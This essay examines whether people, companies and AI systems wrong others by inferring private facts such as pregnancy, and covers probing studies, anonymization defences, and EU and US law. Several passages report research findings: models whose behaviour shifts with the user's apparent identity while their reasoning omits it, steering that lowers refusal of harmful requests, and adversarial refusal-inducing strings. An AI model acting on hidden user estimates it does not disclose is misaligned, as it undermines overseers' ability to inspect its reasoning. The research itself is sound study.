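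Persson and Savulescu also offer a religious argument. If people had a right to privacy, an all-knowing God would constantly violate it, yet believers consider God morally perfect. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, denies that there is any conflict. One could also reply that Ana's right might hold against her colleagues but not against God, because God has no influence over her next promotion review. A more serious problem for Persson and Savulescu's position is that, as they accept, it allows beings with X-ray vision to glance at our homes and learn everything inside without violating any right of ours.

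Mainz raises a related objection, drawing on Thomson's older view that nobody violates a right to privacy simply by knowing something. He assumes that having a thought, even a racist one, violates nobody's rights, although acting on it may. If so, the wrong must lie in how Leo got his evidence or in what he does next.

Basu and Schroeder reply that evidence doesn't determine people's beliefs as fully as the rain example suggests. Suppose four people see the same dark, winged shapes in the sky. One who wants to fly a model aeroplane believes that something is in the way, one who fears birds believes that they are birds, and one who is counting species believes that they are jackdaws. The fourth is hailing a cab and forms no belief about them. A man who hears the name of Taylor Swift's dog and doesn't care needn't form a belief about it either. People also demand more evidence for answers they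 dislike, as tobacco companies did when they investigated whether smoking causes lung cancer.

These examples show that interests influence beliefs, but they don't help Leo much. He can't make himself indifferent to a colleague's pregnancy, and the tobacco companies are a poor model for anyone who wants to be honest with themselves.

A view that Basu and Schroeder take from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi is more useful here. People control which questions they take up, even if the evidence then settles the answer. Basu and Schroeder think this is too little control to explain doxastic wronging, because the husband minds what his wife concluded, not that she wondered. Ana, however, objects to the question itself. "That's none of your business" applies even if the person asking gets the right answer. A duty of privacy can therefore rest on the control that most people have over what they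 investigate.

Munch calls this kind of duty an *indirect* doxastic duty, because a person fulfils it by acting in a way that keeps the belief from forming. Leo would fulfil his by not opening Ana's posts. Mainz points out that such duties might be far-reaching. His data scientist, Tim, might have to avoid a logic course if he knew it would enable him to work out how his neighbour votes.

Once somebody knows a secret, an indirect duty would have to be a duty to forget it. David Matheson, whom Mainz cites, argues that a right to privacy implies that other people have a duty of ignorance. Critics object that nobody can have a duty to become ignorant of what they already know, since that would take something drastic. Matheson replies that people can sometimes lose knowledge by milder means, citing research into forgetting and self-deception. Mainz accepts that this may be possible but thinks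 it would be very strange to require it of Tim, who learned about the truck and the statistics legitimately.

A modest version of the duty avoids the strangest results. Leo should not look for evidence about something Ana evidently wants to keep to herself, unless he has a good reason. This is easy to do and doesn't require him to leave the room when she orders water.

### When an organisation runs a model

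A shop can't claim that it made an inference involuntarily, because somebody has to decide to build a model and run it. Persson and Savulescu distinguish acquiring information from the means of acquiring it, and running a model is clearly a means. Their argument about involuntary belief therefore doesn't excuse the shop. It also doesn't show that the shop acted wrongly, because they don't explain how to tell which means are wrong, and the rights they have in mind are rights over bodies and property.

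The claim that thoughts violate no rights doesn't help the shop much either. Mainz points out that Tim's computer draws the inference for him, and uses this to show that the Inference Principle could survive even if some thoughts did violate rights. But running a program, like hiring a detective, is not a private thought, so Tim can't claim the special protection given to thoughts.

A duty to forget is quite ordinary for a company, since a shop can delete a column of scores in an afternoon. The same duty sounds absurd for a neighbour like Tim, who can't forget what he knows about pickup trucks.

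The excuse applies again when a language model picks up a clue while doing something else. Ana asks a chatbot for gentler running routes. The chatbot has to process her question to answer it well, and a hint of pregnancy may affect its reply even though nobody at the company wanted to know. This makes the chatbot more like Leo at Friday drinks than like Target.

Munch discusses a similar accident, borrowed from Marmor. Bob is playing with a new X-ray machine and points it at what he thinks is a bare wall in Mary's house. Marmor is inclined to think that Bob violates Mary's right to privacy even though he isn't trying to find anything out. Munch treats this as the careless counterpart of deliberate inquiry, much as criminal law recognises careless as well as intentional killing.

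A company that releases a chatbot knows that people's questions often contain clues to their secrets, which in some ways makes its position harder to defend than Bob's. But a chatbot has to read a question to answer it, whereas Bob had no need to point his machine at Mary's wall. If carelessness is the standard, the company should answer for what it could reasonably have avoided. It could avoid saving "probably pregnant" in Ana's profile, mentioning the inference unprompted, or selling it to advertisers. Whether it could also keep the model from making the inference is a technical question.

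The duty not to infer therefore fits best where somebody sets out to get an answer. Where a system picks up clues incidentally, protection has to come mainly from the duties on keeping, using and disclosing. Which case applies depends on what people ask for. If the company later runs a program over its stored conversations to label the pregnant users, it has set out to get an answer, and so has Ana's manager if he pastes her messages into the chatbot and asks whether she is pregnant.

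### Inferences that people would want

Sometimes there is a duty to infer. Mainz observes that a doctor who has to treat a patient also has a duty to form a belief about what is wrong with him. A doctor's professional role calls for this, but other people and companies can also be well placed to help.

Suppose Ana's father starts paying the same gas bill three times a month, and his bank could infer that his memory is failing. A blanket ban on inferring illness would require the bank to say nothing while he lost his savings. But the bank could also use the inference to refuse him a loan. The inference is the same in both cases, and whether it is welcome depends only on what the bank does with it.

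The response matters just as much with signs of suicide risk. A man who asks a chatbot how to rehome his dog, close his accounts and write a will may be emigrating, or he may be in danger. Even a weak inference can justify the chatbot gently asking how he is and mentioning where he could find help, because a wrong guess would cause only a moment's awkwardness. It is far too little to justify the company sending the police to his door, since a wrong guess could then do him serious harm.

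Detecting children is harder, because a company has to assess every user to find them. If a chatbot has a million users, 10 percent of them under 18, a test that catches 80 percent of the children and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults would flag 80,000 children and 45,000 adults. If the company moved everyone flagged to a restricted version, more than a third of them would be adults, who might then have to prove their age. But if the company is forbidden to estimate anyone's age, it might ask all million users for identity documents. A duty not to infer can thus lead companies to collect more data, such as passport scans, which are usually more dangerous if stolen than an age estimate.

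Measuring discrimination requires knowing the least about any individual. A lender that doesn't record race can't directly check whether it charges Black borrowers more than white ones, but it could estimate race from names and neighbourhoods, much as Kenny and colleagues did for voters. Suppose it has equal numbers of Black and white borrowers and labels 90 percent of each group correctly. If Black borrowers pay interest rates one percentage point higher, the lender will measure a gap of 0.8 points, provided that its labelling mistakes are unrelated to the rates people pay. It can correct for those mistakes, report the gap and delete every label. It can do all this without being sure of any one borrower's race or showing the guesses to loan officers.

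A company can always say that its inferences help people. Target could have pointed out that its coupons saved expectant mothers money. A fairer test is whether the people a company scores, including those it gets wrong, would want the inference if they understood it. This test also has limits, because a lender that discriminates would rather nobody checked, and some teenagers would prefer that nobody guessed their age.

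### Banning the inference or banning the use

In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) argues that lawmakers can't decide how to regulate data from the data alone. A record of a lotion purchase is harmless or dangerous depending on what somebody does with it. Solove would make legal protections proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring data. Under this approach, the bank might face few restrictions on warning Ana's father and strict ones on using the same inference against him.

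Rules about use also cover a case that a ban on inference could miss. A shop might train a model only to maximise sales, and the model might learn to send cot coupons to pregnant women without producing a pregnancy score. The shop could truthfully say it had never tried to find out who was pregnant. A rule against targeting people based on pregnancy could still apply, because it would depend on how the shop treated its customers.

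The main weakness of such rules is that Ana can seldom see how anyone used an inference. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a company has a pregnancy model, but proving why a manager promoted somebody else is much harder.

The objection that belief is involuntary also applies here. Suppose the law lets a manager read that Ana is probably pregnant but forbids him to let it affect her promotion. He can't choose to forget what he read. Persson and Savulescu would say that his decision is still an act he controls, which is true if he consciously marks her down but less clear if he merely comes to feel that she seems less committed lately. Anyone who thinks people can't control their beliefs has a good reason to keep the score from reaching the manager.

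Perhaps nobody has treated Ana badly, and she simply doesn't want the shop to know. Lawmakers who base a rule on harm must also decide whether that counts as one. If it does, they come close to banning the inference. If it doesn't, she has no complaint under the rule until the shop does something worse.

Exceptions can bring the two kinds of rule closer together. Lawmakers could ban inferences about health but permit warnings to the person concerned, or they could permit the inferences and ban a long list of uses. The two laws might have the same result in every case their drafters had thought of. But a company with a new use in mind would have to wait for an exception under the first law, while under the second it could go ahead until somebody added that use to the list.

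Munch's view supports making the company wait. He compares predictive algorithms with police raids, which reasonable suspicion can justify, and suggests there may be a compelling case for banning the use of such algorithms on private matters where nobody has a legitimate cause. The bank and the lender could still use them under such a ban, but somebody must decide which causes are legitimate, and a company with a useful new idea may wait a long time for that decision.

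A ban on the inference itself would block some warnings because no lawmaker foresaw the need for them. If the law banned only harmful uses, a shop could keep an accurate list of its pregnant customers as long as it did nothing harmful with the list. Ana could reasonably want the inference banned at her grocery shop, where she would lose a few coupons, but only harmful uses banned at her father's bank.

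## Can a system be built not to infer?

A grocery shop can obey a ban on inferring pregnancy by not building a model like Pole's. A company that runs a chatbot has no separate model to leave out, because the same program answers Ana's question about gentler running routes and picks up the hint in it. If the company's engineers promise that the chatbot "doesn't infer" pregnancy, they could mean any of four things.

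| The promise | What it means when Ana asks about routes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Not representing | Nothing in the model's internal state reflects that she may be pregnant | Very little |
| Not using | No estimate of pregnancy affects the routes, prices or tone she gets | Somebody could still extract the estimate |
| Not stating | The chatbot never mentions pregnancy | It could still steer her towards products for expectant mothers |
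| Not storing | No note about pregnancy outlasts the conversation | Anything during the conversation, and a fresh inference next time |

A company can keep a promise that its system won't state what it infers about users, yet break a promise that the system won't use it. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave AI models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Claude Sonnet 5 was 7 percentage points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious if they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, and 14 points more likely if they seemed to come from the linguist Emily Bender. Yet fewer than 1 percent of the reasoning records from the main experiments mentioned who the user was, although the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning. The researchers supplied the names, so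 the result concerns how models use a fact about the user, not how they infer one.

### Estimates that nobody programmed

A language model learns by predicting the next words in a text, and it predicts better if its internal state reflects who is probably writing. A pregnant woman, a man with a bad knee and an eighty-year-old would probably finish the sentence "I used to run ten miles, but these days" differently. Nobody has to program the model to tell them apart, because training strengthens whatever internal patterns improve the predictions.

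In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns in Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta. They had language models write thousands of conversations while playing users of a given age, gender, education or social class. They fed each conversation to Llama, added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute), and recorded the model's internal numbers at that point. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the attribute from those numbers. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were 98 percent accurate for age, 94 percent for gender, 96 percent for education and 97 percent for class.

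The probes' accuracy can't establish that Llama formed an estimate of its user. Viegas (2024), who co-wrote the study, asked in a talk whether a probe that labels someone wealthy after "I own a Rolls-Royce" has found an attribute of the user or only of the words. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested this by predicting the attributes from the same conversations without a language model, using only counts of words and short strings of letters. These predictions were 98, 92, 97 and 96 percent accurate. Garg adds that Llama may still have formed an estimate.

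A second experiment by Chen, Wu and colleagues is harder to explain away. They pushed the model's internal numbers in the direction that a probe associated with a user trait, such as low social class, and then asked the model a question. When they asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's class to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. GPT-4 could match pairs of answers to the settings that produced them at least 93 percent of the time. The experiment clearly shows that the pattern can affect the chatbot's answers, but not how much it normally does, because the push was strong and the researchers had chosen questions whose answers were likely to vary.

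In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 58,000 texts rather than invented users. Nearly half were real conversations with chatbots, and the rest were prompts designed to get around safety rules. They ran a conversation through one copy of a model and compressed its internal state into 128 numbers. They added these numbers to a second copy, which was given only a multiple-choice question about the user, and adjusted the compression until the second copy's answers matched those the model gave after processing the conversation. Altering the 128 numbers then flipped 78 percent of Llama 3.1's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 13 percent for a random change of the same size. It also flipped 37 percent of the answers about other attributes, so the estimates are not independent. The study measures the model's answers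 about a user, whether or not they are true.

Strictly speaking, any model that can answer Ana's question must contain some information about her pregnancy. Anyone who can tell from the model's internal state that she asked for gentler routes has a clue that she is pregnant. Engineers could prevent this only by removing her question. Differential privacy has the same problem with a user's message.

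Developers can more realistically aim to stop a model's estimate of a user's traits from affecting its answers. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) found an internal signal in five models that tracked how demographic hints changed the models' recommendations. Removing the signal could suppress a hint's influence, often better than instructing the model to ignore demographics, with little harm to general performance. But removing one attribute's influence while leaving the others intact worked only for some models and attributes.

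### Proxies

Removing an attribute may not help if something else can do its work. Statisticians call a feature that stands in for another a *proxy*.

Suppose Ana's employer trains promotion software on the records of 1,000 women, 100 of whom were pregnant when managers considered them. The managers promoted half of the women who weren't pregnant and a tenth of those who were. The engineers delete the pregnancy column but keep the attendance records, which show a run of morning absences for 80 of the pregnant women and 90 of the others. The managers had ignored these absences.

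| Attendance | Pregnant women promoted | Other women promoted | Share of all promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning absences | 8 of 80 | 45 of 90 | 31% |
| No such absences | 2 of 20 | 405 of 810 | 49% |

The software can learn only from the last column, so it learns to mark women down for absences. On average, it gives pregnant women a 35 percent chance of promotion and the others 47 percent. This 12-point gap is smaller than the managers' 40-point gap, but it could grow if the software found more proxies, such as cancelled trips. The 90 women who missed mornings for other reasons are now marked down too. Nothing in the software refers to pregnancy, and nobody has inferred that any particular woman is pregnant.

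Deleting the attendance records would remove this proxy, along with information the employer may need for good reasons. The engineers would need the deleted pregnancy column to measure the gap.

Language models can use proxies too. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the wording of requests to a model and the name at the end. Wording associated with women or men affected the answers, but the name did not, even though a probe could recover the name's gender from the model's internal state up to 72 percent of the time. A developer who tested for bias by swapping "Emma" for "James" would have found none. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examines whether the subjects people bring up can also stand in for their background.

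A developer could instead train a system so that its outputs reveal as little as possible about an attribute. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, do this for chains of AI agents that pass work along. They penalise each agent for the *mutual information* between its output and a sensitive variable, which measures how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. But limiting each agent doesn't guarantee the same limit for the chain. For five agents, the worst-case bound they prove on leakage is 31 times the limit on each one. A more basic drawback is that protecting Ana would require training examples labelled by pregnancy, so the developer would have to collect the kind of sensitive data the method is meant to protect.

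### Removing the clues

People who can't rely on developers can try to change what a model reads. Staab and colleagues, who had shown that GPT-4 could infer personal facts from Reddit comments, used that ability in a defence called *adversarial anonymization*. One language model tries to infer an attribute from a text, and another rewrites the text to remove the clues. These steps repeat until the first model's inferences have low confidence, the text stops changing, or the process reaches a fixed number of rounds.

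Yan, Liang and colleagues refine the method in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (February 2026). Their version, TRACE, also gives the rewriting model a list of the most revealing words and a step-by-step account of the inference. They can then append a string of text that makes a model refuse to profile the writer. They find the string by swapping pieces of it until the model is likely to start its reply with something like "I cannot". The table shows the share of attributes that four models guessed correctly in SynthPAI, a collection of comments by invented users, with GPT-4o as the rewriting model.

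| Model that guesses | Original text | Adversarial anonymization | TRACE | Refusal string alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 28% | 25% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 35% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 42% | 34% | Not available |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 44% | 35% | Not available |

TRACE roughly halved every model's accuracy, but GPT-4o and Gemini still inferred more from the rewritten comments than the two small Llama models did. All four models are now old, and current ones would probably infer more.

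The writer has to do this before posting, and gives up some of what they wanted to say. In one example, a James Bond fan calls himself "a bloke in Montreal" and imagines standing in for Sean Connery. After the rewriting, he is "a person in a city" who likes "those famous movies". The model still inferred his sex, but wrongly guessed female instead of male. A language model graded TRACE's texts on meaning, readability and invented content, and gave them average scores of 81 and 87 percent in two tests. A Bond fan might rate the rewritten post lower because it no longer mentions Bond.

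The refusal string leaves the writer's own words unchanged, but it relies on how particular models respond. To tune it, the researchers need the probability a model assigns to each next word, which they couldn't get for GPT-4o or Gemini. A human reader would ignore the string, and a snooper using a model can first remove anything suspicious-looking from the text. On another set of invented comments, Llama 3.1 correctly guessed 57 percent of the attributes with no defence and none with the string. After GPT-4o cleaned the text this way, Llama guessed 34 percent correctly.

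Someone who doesn't want to rewrite all their posts could look for the few that an inference relies on. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) describes a tool that turns a person's posts into a network of jobs, places, habits and relationships, and records which post each part came from. When GPT-4o infers an attribute from the network, the tool lists the posts behind the inference. GPT-4o correctly inferred 86.7 percent of the attributes in SynthPAI from the network, compared with 88.7 percent from the posts themselves. On real Reddit histories, the tool typically listed only about 3 percent of a person's posts for each inference.

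To see whether the cited posts mattered, Khan and colleagues selected 30 users from each collection whose attributes the tool had inferred correctly, deleted those posts and ran it again. On SynthPAI, the success rate fell from 100 to 66 percent, compared with 81 percent when they deleted the same number of random posts. On Reddit, the figures were 73 and 88 percent. In one case, the tool had inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life, but guessed a medium income once the cited posts were gone. Most inferences survived, though, because people leave the same clue in many places. A stronger model may also find clues that GPT-4o missed, so the writer would have to repeat the search and delete more posts each time. The tool is also just as useful to someone trying to infer the writer's attributes.

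Developers could spare writers this work by making their models refuse to profile people, as GPT-4o did for 30 percent of the people IcebergExplorer investigated. But a request to use somebody's comments to guess where they live looks harmless, and a rule strict enough to block it could also stop a historian from working out who wrote an anonymous letter. A snooper can also switch to an open model that doesn't refuse, so refusals by other models protect people less as open models improve.

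A model's refusals can also depend on inference. Holmov and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 harmful requests and shifted its internal estimate of the user's intentions from hostile to benign, which lowered its refusal rate from 98 percent to 62 percent. A model with no estimate of its users' intentions might be worse at deciding when to refuse.

A phone could warn its owner before it shares data that could reveal something private. When an app asks for access to "Contacts", the permission screen could add that a contact list can reveal someone's religion. The phone's maker would have to write the warning, and an owner who refused access would lose whatever the app does with contacts. It is unclear whether a warning would change what people allow, since the Priva-See study recorded only their intentions. A warning also covers only what models can infer when the owner reads it, and an app that keeps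 copies of her photos can run a better model on them next year. The friends in her contact list never see the warning.

### How could an outsider tell?

If a company says its chatbot makes no inferences about pregnancy, an inspector can't confirm this by asking the chatbot, because language models are unreliable at explaining their own answers. Reading the model's reasoning has also become less useful. When Zhong and colleagues told models that the user was Amanda Askell, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who she was in 30 percent of its reasoning records. The later Opus 4.7 did so in fewer than 2 percent, though her identity still changed its behaviour. Holmov and colleagues warn that training a model not to state its estimate of a user may leave the estimate's influence in place and make it harder to inspect.

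An inspector with access to the model's internal state could look for the estimate there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates this state into ordinary sentences, which sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the sentences suggested that the model had taken the writer for a native Russian speaker. The researchers used this clue to find faulty training data.

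But some of the tool's sentences are false, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check them by observing a model's beliefs directly. If pregnancy never appears in the tool's output, the tool may have missed the estimate. The company can also dispute a probe that finds pregnancy by making Garg's point that the probe may have found only the user's words.

Testing what a system does is easier. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's visible choices can reveal how hidden information about a user influenced them. An inspector could send the chatbot pairs of conversations that differ only in a clue to pregnancy and compare the results. If the clue raised the share of users who see a certain advertisement from 10 to 20 percent, about 200 conversations of each kind would usually be enough to detect the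 difference. If the share rose only to 11 percent, the inspector would need about 15,000 of each. The inspector also has to pick the right clue, and as the experiment with names and wording showed, the obvious one may have no effect. Even a perfect test of this kind detects only the use of an inference, so a chatbot that estimated every user's chance of being pregnant but did nothing with the result would pass.

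An inspector can, however, search a database for a field called "probably pregnant", find out which programs read it, and look for a purpose-built model like Pole's. A duty not to infer therefore tends to become a duty not to build such models, store their results or act on them. If the law demanded more, companies would have no way to prove they had complied, and little risk of being caught if they hadn't. A rule about storage also has to cover more than the label, because if the company deletes "probably pregnant" but keeps Ana's conversations, it can make the same inference again.

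## How the law treats inferred facts

An inspector who finds "probably pregnant" in a shop's database can do little about it unless a law covers inferred facts. Some laws protect categories of sensitive data, while others give people rights over inferences or forbid particular ones. Some regulators act only when a company uses or sells an inference.

### Sensitive data by deduction

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 9 prohibits organisations from processing data "revealing" someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Merely storing such data counts as processing. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but an ordinary business interest is not one of them.

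The text doesn't make clear whether a deducible fact counts. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up the question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called *OT* after the applicant's initials. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online, including information about spouses and partners. OT had failed to file one. The law firm Wiggin reports that the Court thought publishing partners' names went further than necessary, because the authorities could have referred to partners generically.

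Anyone who reads that a man's partner is called Jonas can deduce that the man is probably gay or bisexual, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. The Court held, based on the wording of Article 9, that data can "reveal" a fact that a reader has to deduce or work out by comparing sources. It refused to protect sexual orientation less than religion just because the article uses the word "concerning" for health and sex life, which seems to require a closer link. It did so partly because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that reveal something about a person's health. The Court added that leaving out indirect revelations would make the strong protection Article 9 is meant to give much less effective.

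By this reasoning, a wife's name also indicates something about her husband's sexual orientation, so nearly every declaration that named a partner contained sensitive data.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court applied Article 9 to Facebook's practice of combining people's activity on other websites and apps with their accounts. It held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. European law therefore protects Bea, whom the shop wrongly scored as pregnant, as well as Ana, although many philosophers think that people can lose privacy only about truths. A chatbot company also cannot escape Article 9 on the grounds that it never meant to learn about anyone's pregnancy.

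*Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The Court held that a customer's name, address and order were health data, even though some customers were presumably buying for somebody else. It was enough that the medicines were probably for the customer, but the Court did not say how probable this had to be. Based on her purchases alone, there is a 25 percent chance that Ana is pregnant. A court could reasonably decide either way at that probability, but the shop would have a weak case if it were 99 percent.

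In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court also considered what people give up by speaking openly. The privacy activist Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Facebook to process other data about his orientation to personalise advertising. The ruling is close to Rumbold and Wilson's view of waiver, that a person who makes one thing public keeps their right over the rest.

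These rulings make compliance harder. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warns that deleting sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, because companies also have to check for proxies. An employer that deletes its pregnancy column but keeps the record of morning absences could still be processing health data.

### The attempt to overturn *OT*

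In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, prepared a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact about a specific person. noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), which compares the old and new wording, shows that the drafters were responding to *OT*. They removed the word "concerning", rewrote the definition of health data to match, and excluded facts that someone could infer only through "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", a phrase that closely follows the Court's wording.

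The draft's explanatory text also excluded cases where the sensitive fact did not concern a particular person "with certainty", so a pregnancy score would have fallen outside Article 9 even if it were 99 percent reliable.

The drafters argued that data that reveal something only indirectly rarely create significant risks, and that the GDPR's general rules are enough for them. This is plausible for a partner's name in an address book, but much less so for a profile that a company has compiled. noyb points out that someone who announced her cancer would have kept the extra protection, while someone who hid it would have lost that protection if a company deduced her illness. The group also describes a woman who lost her baby during pregnancy. She had never mentioned the pregnancy online, but for years she received ads for children's products that matched the age her child would have been.

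The Commission removed the change before publishing the official proposal. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls the change the most controversial part of the leaked version. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" that it was dropped (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

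The official proposal did include a new exception for AI, which would let sensitive data stay in a training set or a model if removing them took disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would weaken protection for both inferred and explicit data. European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* warns that a company could collect sensitive data and then argue that the data had become too difficult to remove.

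National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have since worked on a narrower version. Their leaked June 2026 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), limits the exception to sensitive data that end up in a system incidentally, despite the company's efforts to keep them out. It excludes anything people give the system while using it. If that wording becomes law, a chatbot company could not rely on the exception for Ana's question about gentler running routes.

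EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the position also adds safeguards to the AI exception, and that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in November. The amendments are not yet law, so *OT* still determines how courts read Article 9.

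### Inferences as personal data

California's Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 explicitly includes inferences in its definition of personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes, among other things. The Act also gives people a right to know what personal information a business holds about them.

In March 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, published an opinion concluding that that right covers inferences a business has generated itself, even if the business drew them from public records that it would not have to disclose. The right doesn't cover an inference that isn't part of a profile, so a shop that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel need not report it. Bonta also concluded that a business can keep its model secret, but that to withhold an inference about a customer, it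 has to show that the inference itself is a trade secret.

Under this law, Ana could ask the shop for her data and learn that it had scored her as pregnant. Bea could ask the shop to correct her score, because the statute now includes a right to correct inaccurate information. But the right to delete covers only information a business collected *from* the consumer, so it doesn't cover a score the shop produced. Custers and Vrabec think European law does almost the reverse, letting people have an inference erased but not corrected.

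Newer state laws do more than let people look.

| State | When an inference is covered | What a business must do |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (rules of 2023) | The business uses it to indicate a sensitive fact, such as religion or a health condition | Get consent, or meet strict conditions that include deleting it within 24 hours |
| Washington (act of 2023) | It links someone to health information, even if it comes from data that have nothing to do with health | Get consent, unless a product the person asked for requires it, and get signed permission before selling it |
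| Maryland (in force since October 2025) | The business uses personal data to identify someone's health status | Process it only if strictly necessary for a product the person asked for, and never sell it |

Washington's Attorney General illustrates the state's act with the Target case. A record that someone bought toilet paper or deodorant is ordinarily not health data, but a "pregnancy prediction score" based on such purchases is health data. The shop can therefore keep ordinary sales records without special permission, as long as it doesn't use them to work out who is pregnant. Colorado's 24-hour rule makes an allowance for businesses that delete their inferences within a day, like the doctor on the train who burns her notebook every evening. A business can use the rule only if the purpose of the inference would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the business shares the inference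 with nobody.

These laws place the duty close to the act Ana objects to, but they have a gap that the European rule doesn't. In *Meta*, it didn't matter what the company was trying to find out, but the American definitions mostly depend on what a business does with the data. If a shop's sales model learned to send cot coupons to pregnant women without labelling them as pregnant, the shop could argue that it never identified anyone's health status.

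### Inferences that nobody may draw

The EU's AI Act bans a few kinds of inference. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use people's biometric data, such as their faces, voices or ways of walking, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

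Both bans have exceptions. The ban on inferring traits allows developers to label or filter biometric datasets they acquired lawfully, for instance to check that a photo collection includes enough people of each race. It also has an exception for police categorising biometric data. Employers and schools may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, although under the narrow reading in the Commission's guidelines, general monitoring of employees' stress doesn't count as a safety measure. The Act doesn't treat pain or tiredness as emotions, so a system may warn a lorry driver who is falling asleep.

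The legislators gave two reasons for the emotion ban. They doubted that such systems are reliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they thought employees and pupils have too little power to object. Better technology could weaken the first reason but would strengthen the second, because an employee has more to fear from a system that identifies her mood correctly.

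Kosinski's two studies illustrate the limits of these bans. A company in the EU may not sell a system that infers sexual orientation from faces, but the AI Act's ban doesn't cover one that infers it from Facebook Likes, because Likes aren't biometric data. Yet the Likes model distinguished gay from straight men at least as well as the face model did from a single photo. The guidelines likewise apply the emotion ban only to biometric data. An employer may not use software to infer from an employee's voice that she is unhappy, but the ban doesn't stop the employer from inferring the same from her emails.

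Health is also missing from the list of traits, so the Act would not prohibit the camera above the train door from diagnosing Parkinson's disease. The railway company would still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. One reason to leave health out is that patients often want a system to look for signs of illness, whereas few people need one to infer their religion.

### Rules on use

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices and has no list of forbidden inferences. In 2024 it used that law against several companies that dealt in phone location data. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

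The data broker X-Mode allegedly sold a clinical research company lists of people around Columbus, Ohio, who had visited a cardiologist, endocrinologist or gastroenterologist and then a pharmacy. InMarket sorted people into nearly 2,000 advertising groups with names such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". In its complaint against Gravy Analytics, the FTC listed the sale of sensitive inferences from location data as an unfair practice, separate from the sale of the data itself.

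The resulting orders restrict how these companies may use data about visits to sensitive places, including clinics, places of worship and union offices. InMarket may no longer offer products that target people based on such visits. Gravy Analytics had to delete old location data and anything it had built from that data, unless it had people's consent or made the data anonymous. Its order has exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

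To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that people can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Inferences can easily meet the second condition, since Ana can't avoid one she doesn't foresee. The first is harder to meet if the shop keeps its list secret and does nothing with it, a problem for any rule based on harm. Each order also binds only one company, so other data brokers may continue the same practice unless the FTC notices.

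Europe also restricts use. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data. Combined with *OT*, this should cover an advertisement aimed at Ana because a platform inferred her pregnancy, though she would rarely be able to tell that this was why she saw it.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) argued that European law gives people control over the data that go into an analysis but very little over the inferences drawn from them. It called inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct, delete or object to them than they have over other data. The CJEU had encouraged this weaker protection. In *Nowak*, for instance, it held that an Irish exam candidate's answers and the examiner's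 comments were his personal data, but that he couldn't use data protection law to correct his answers after the exam.

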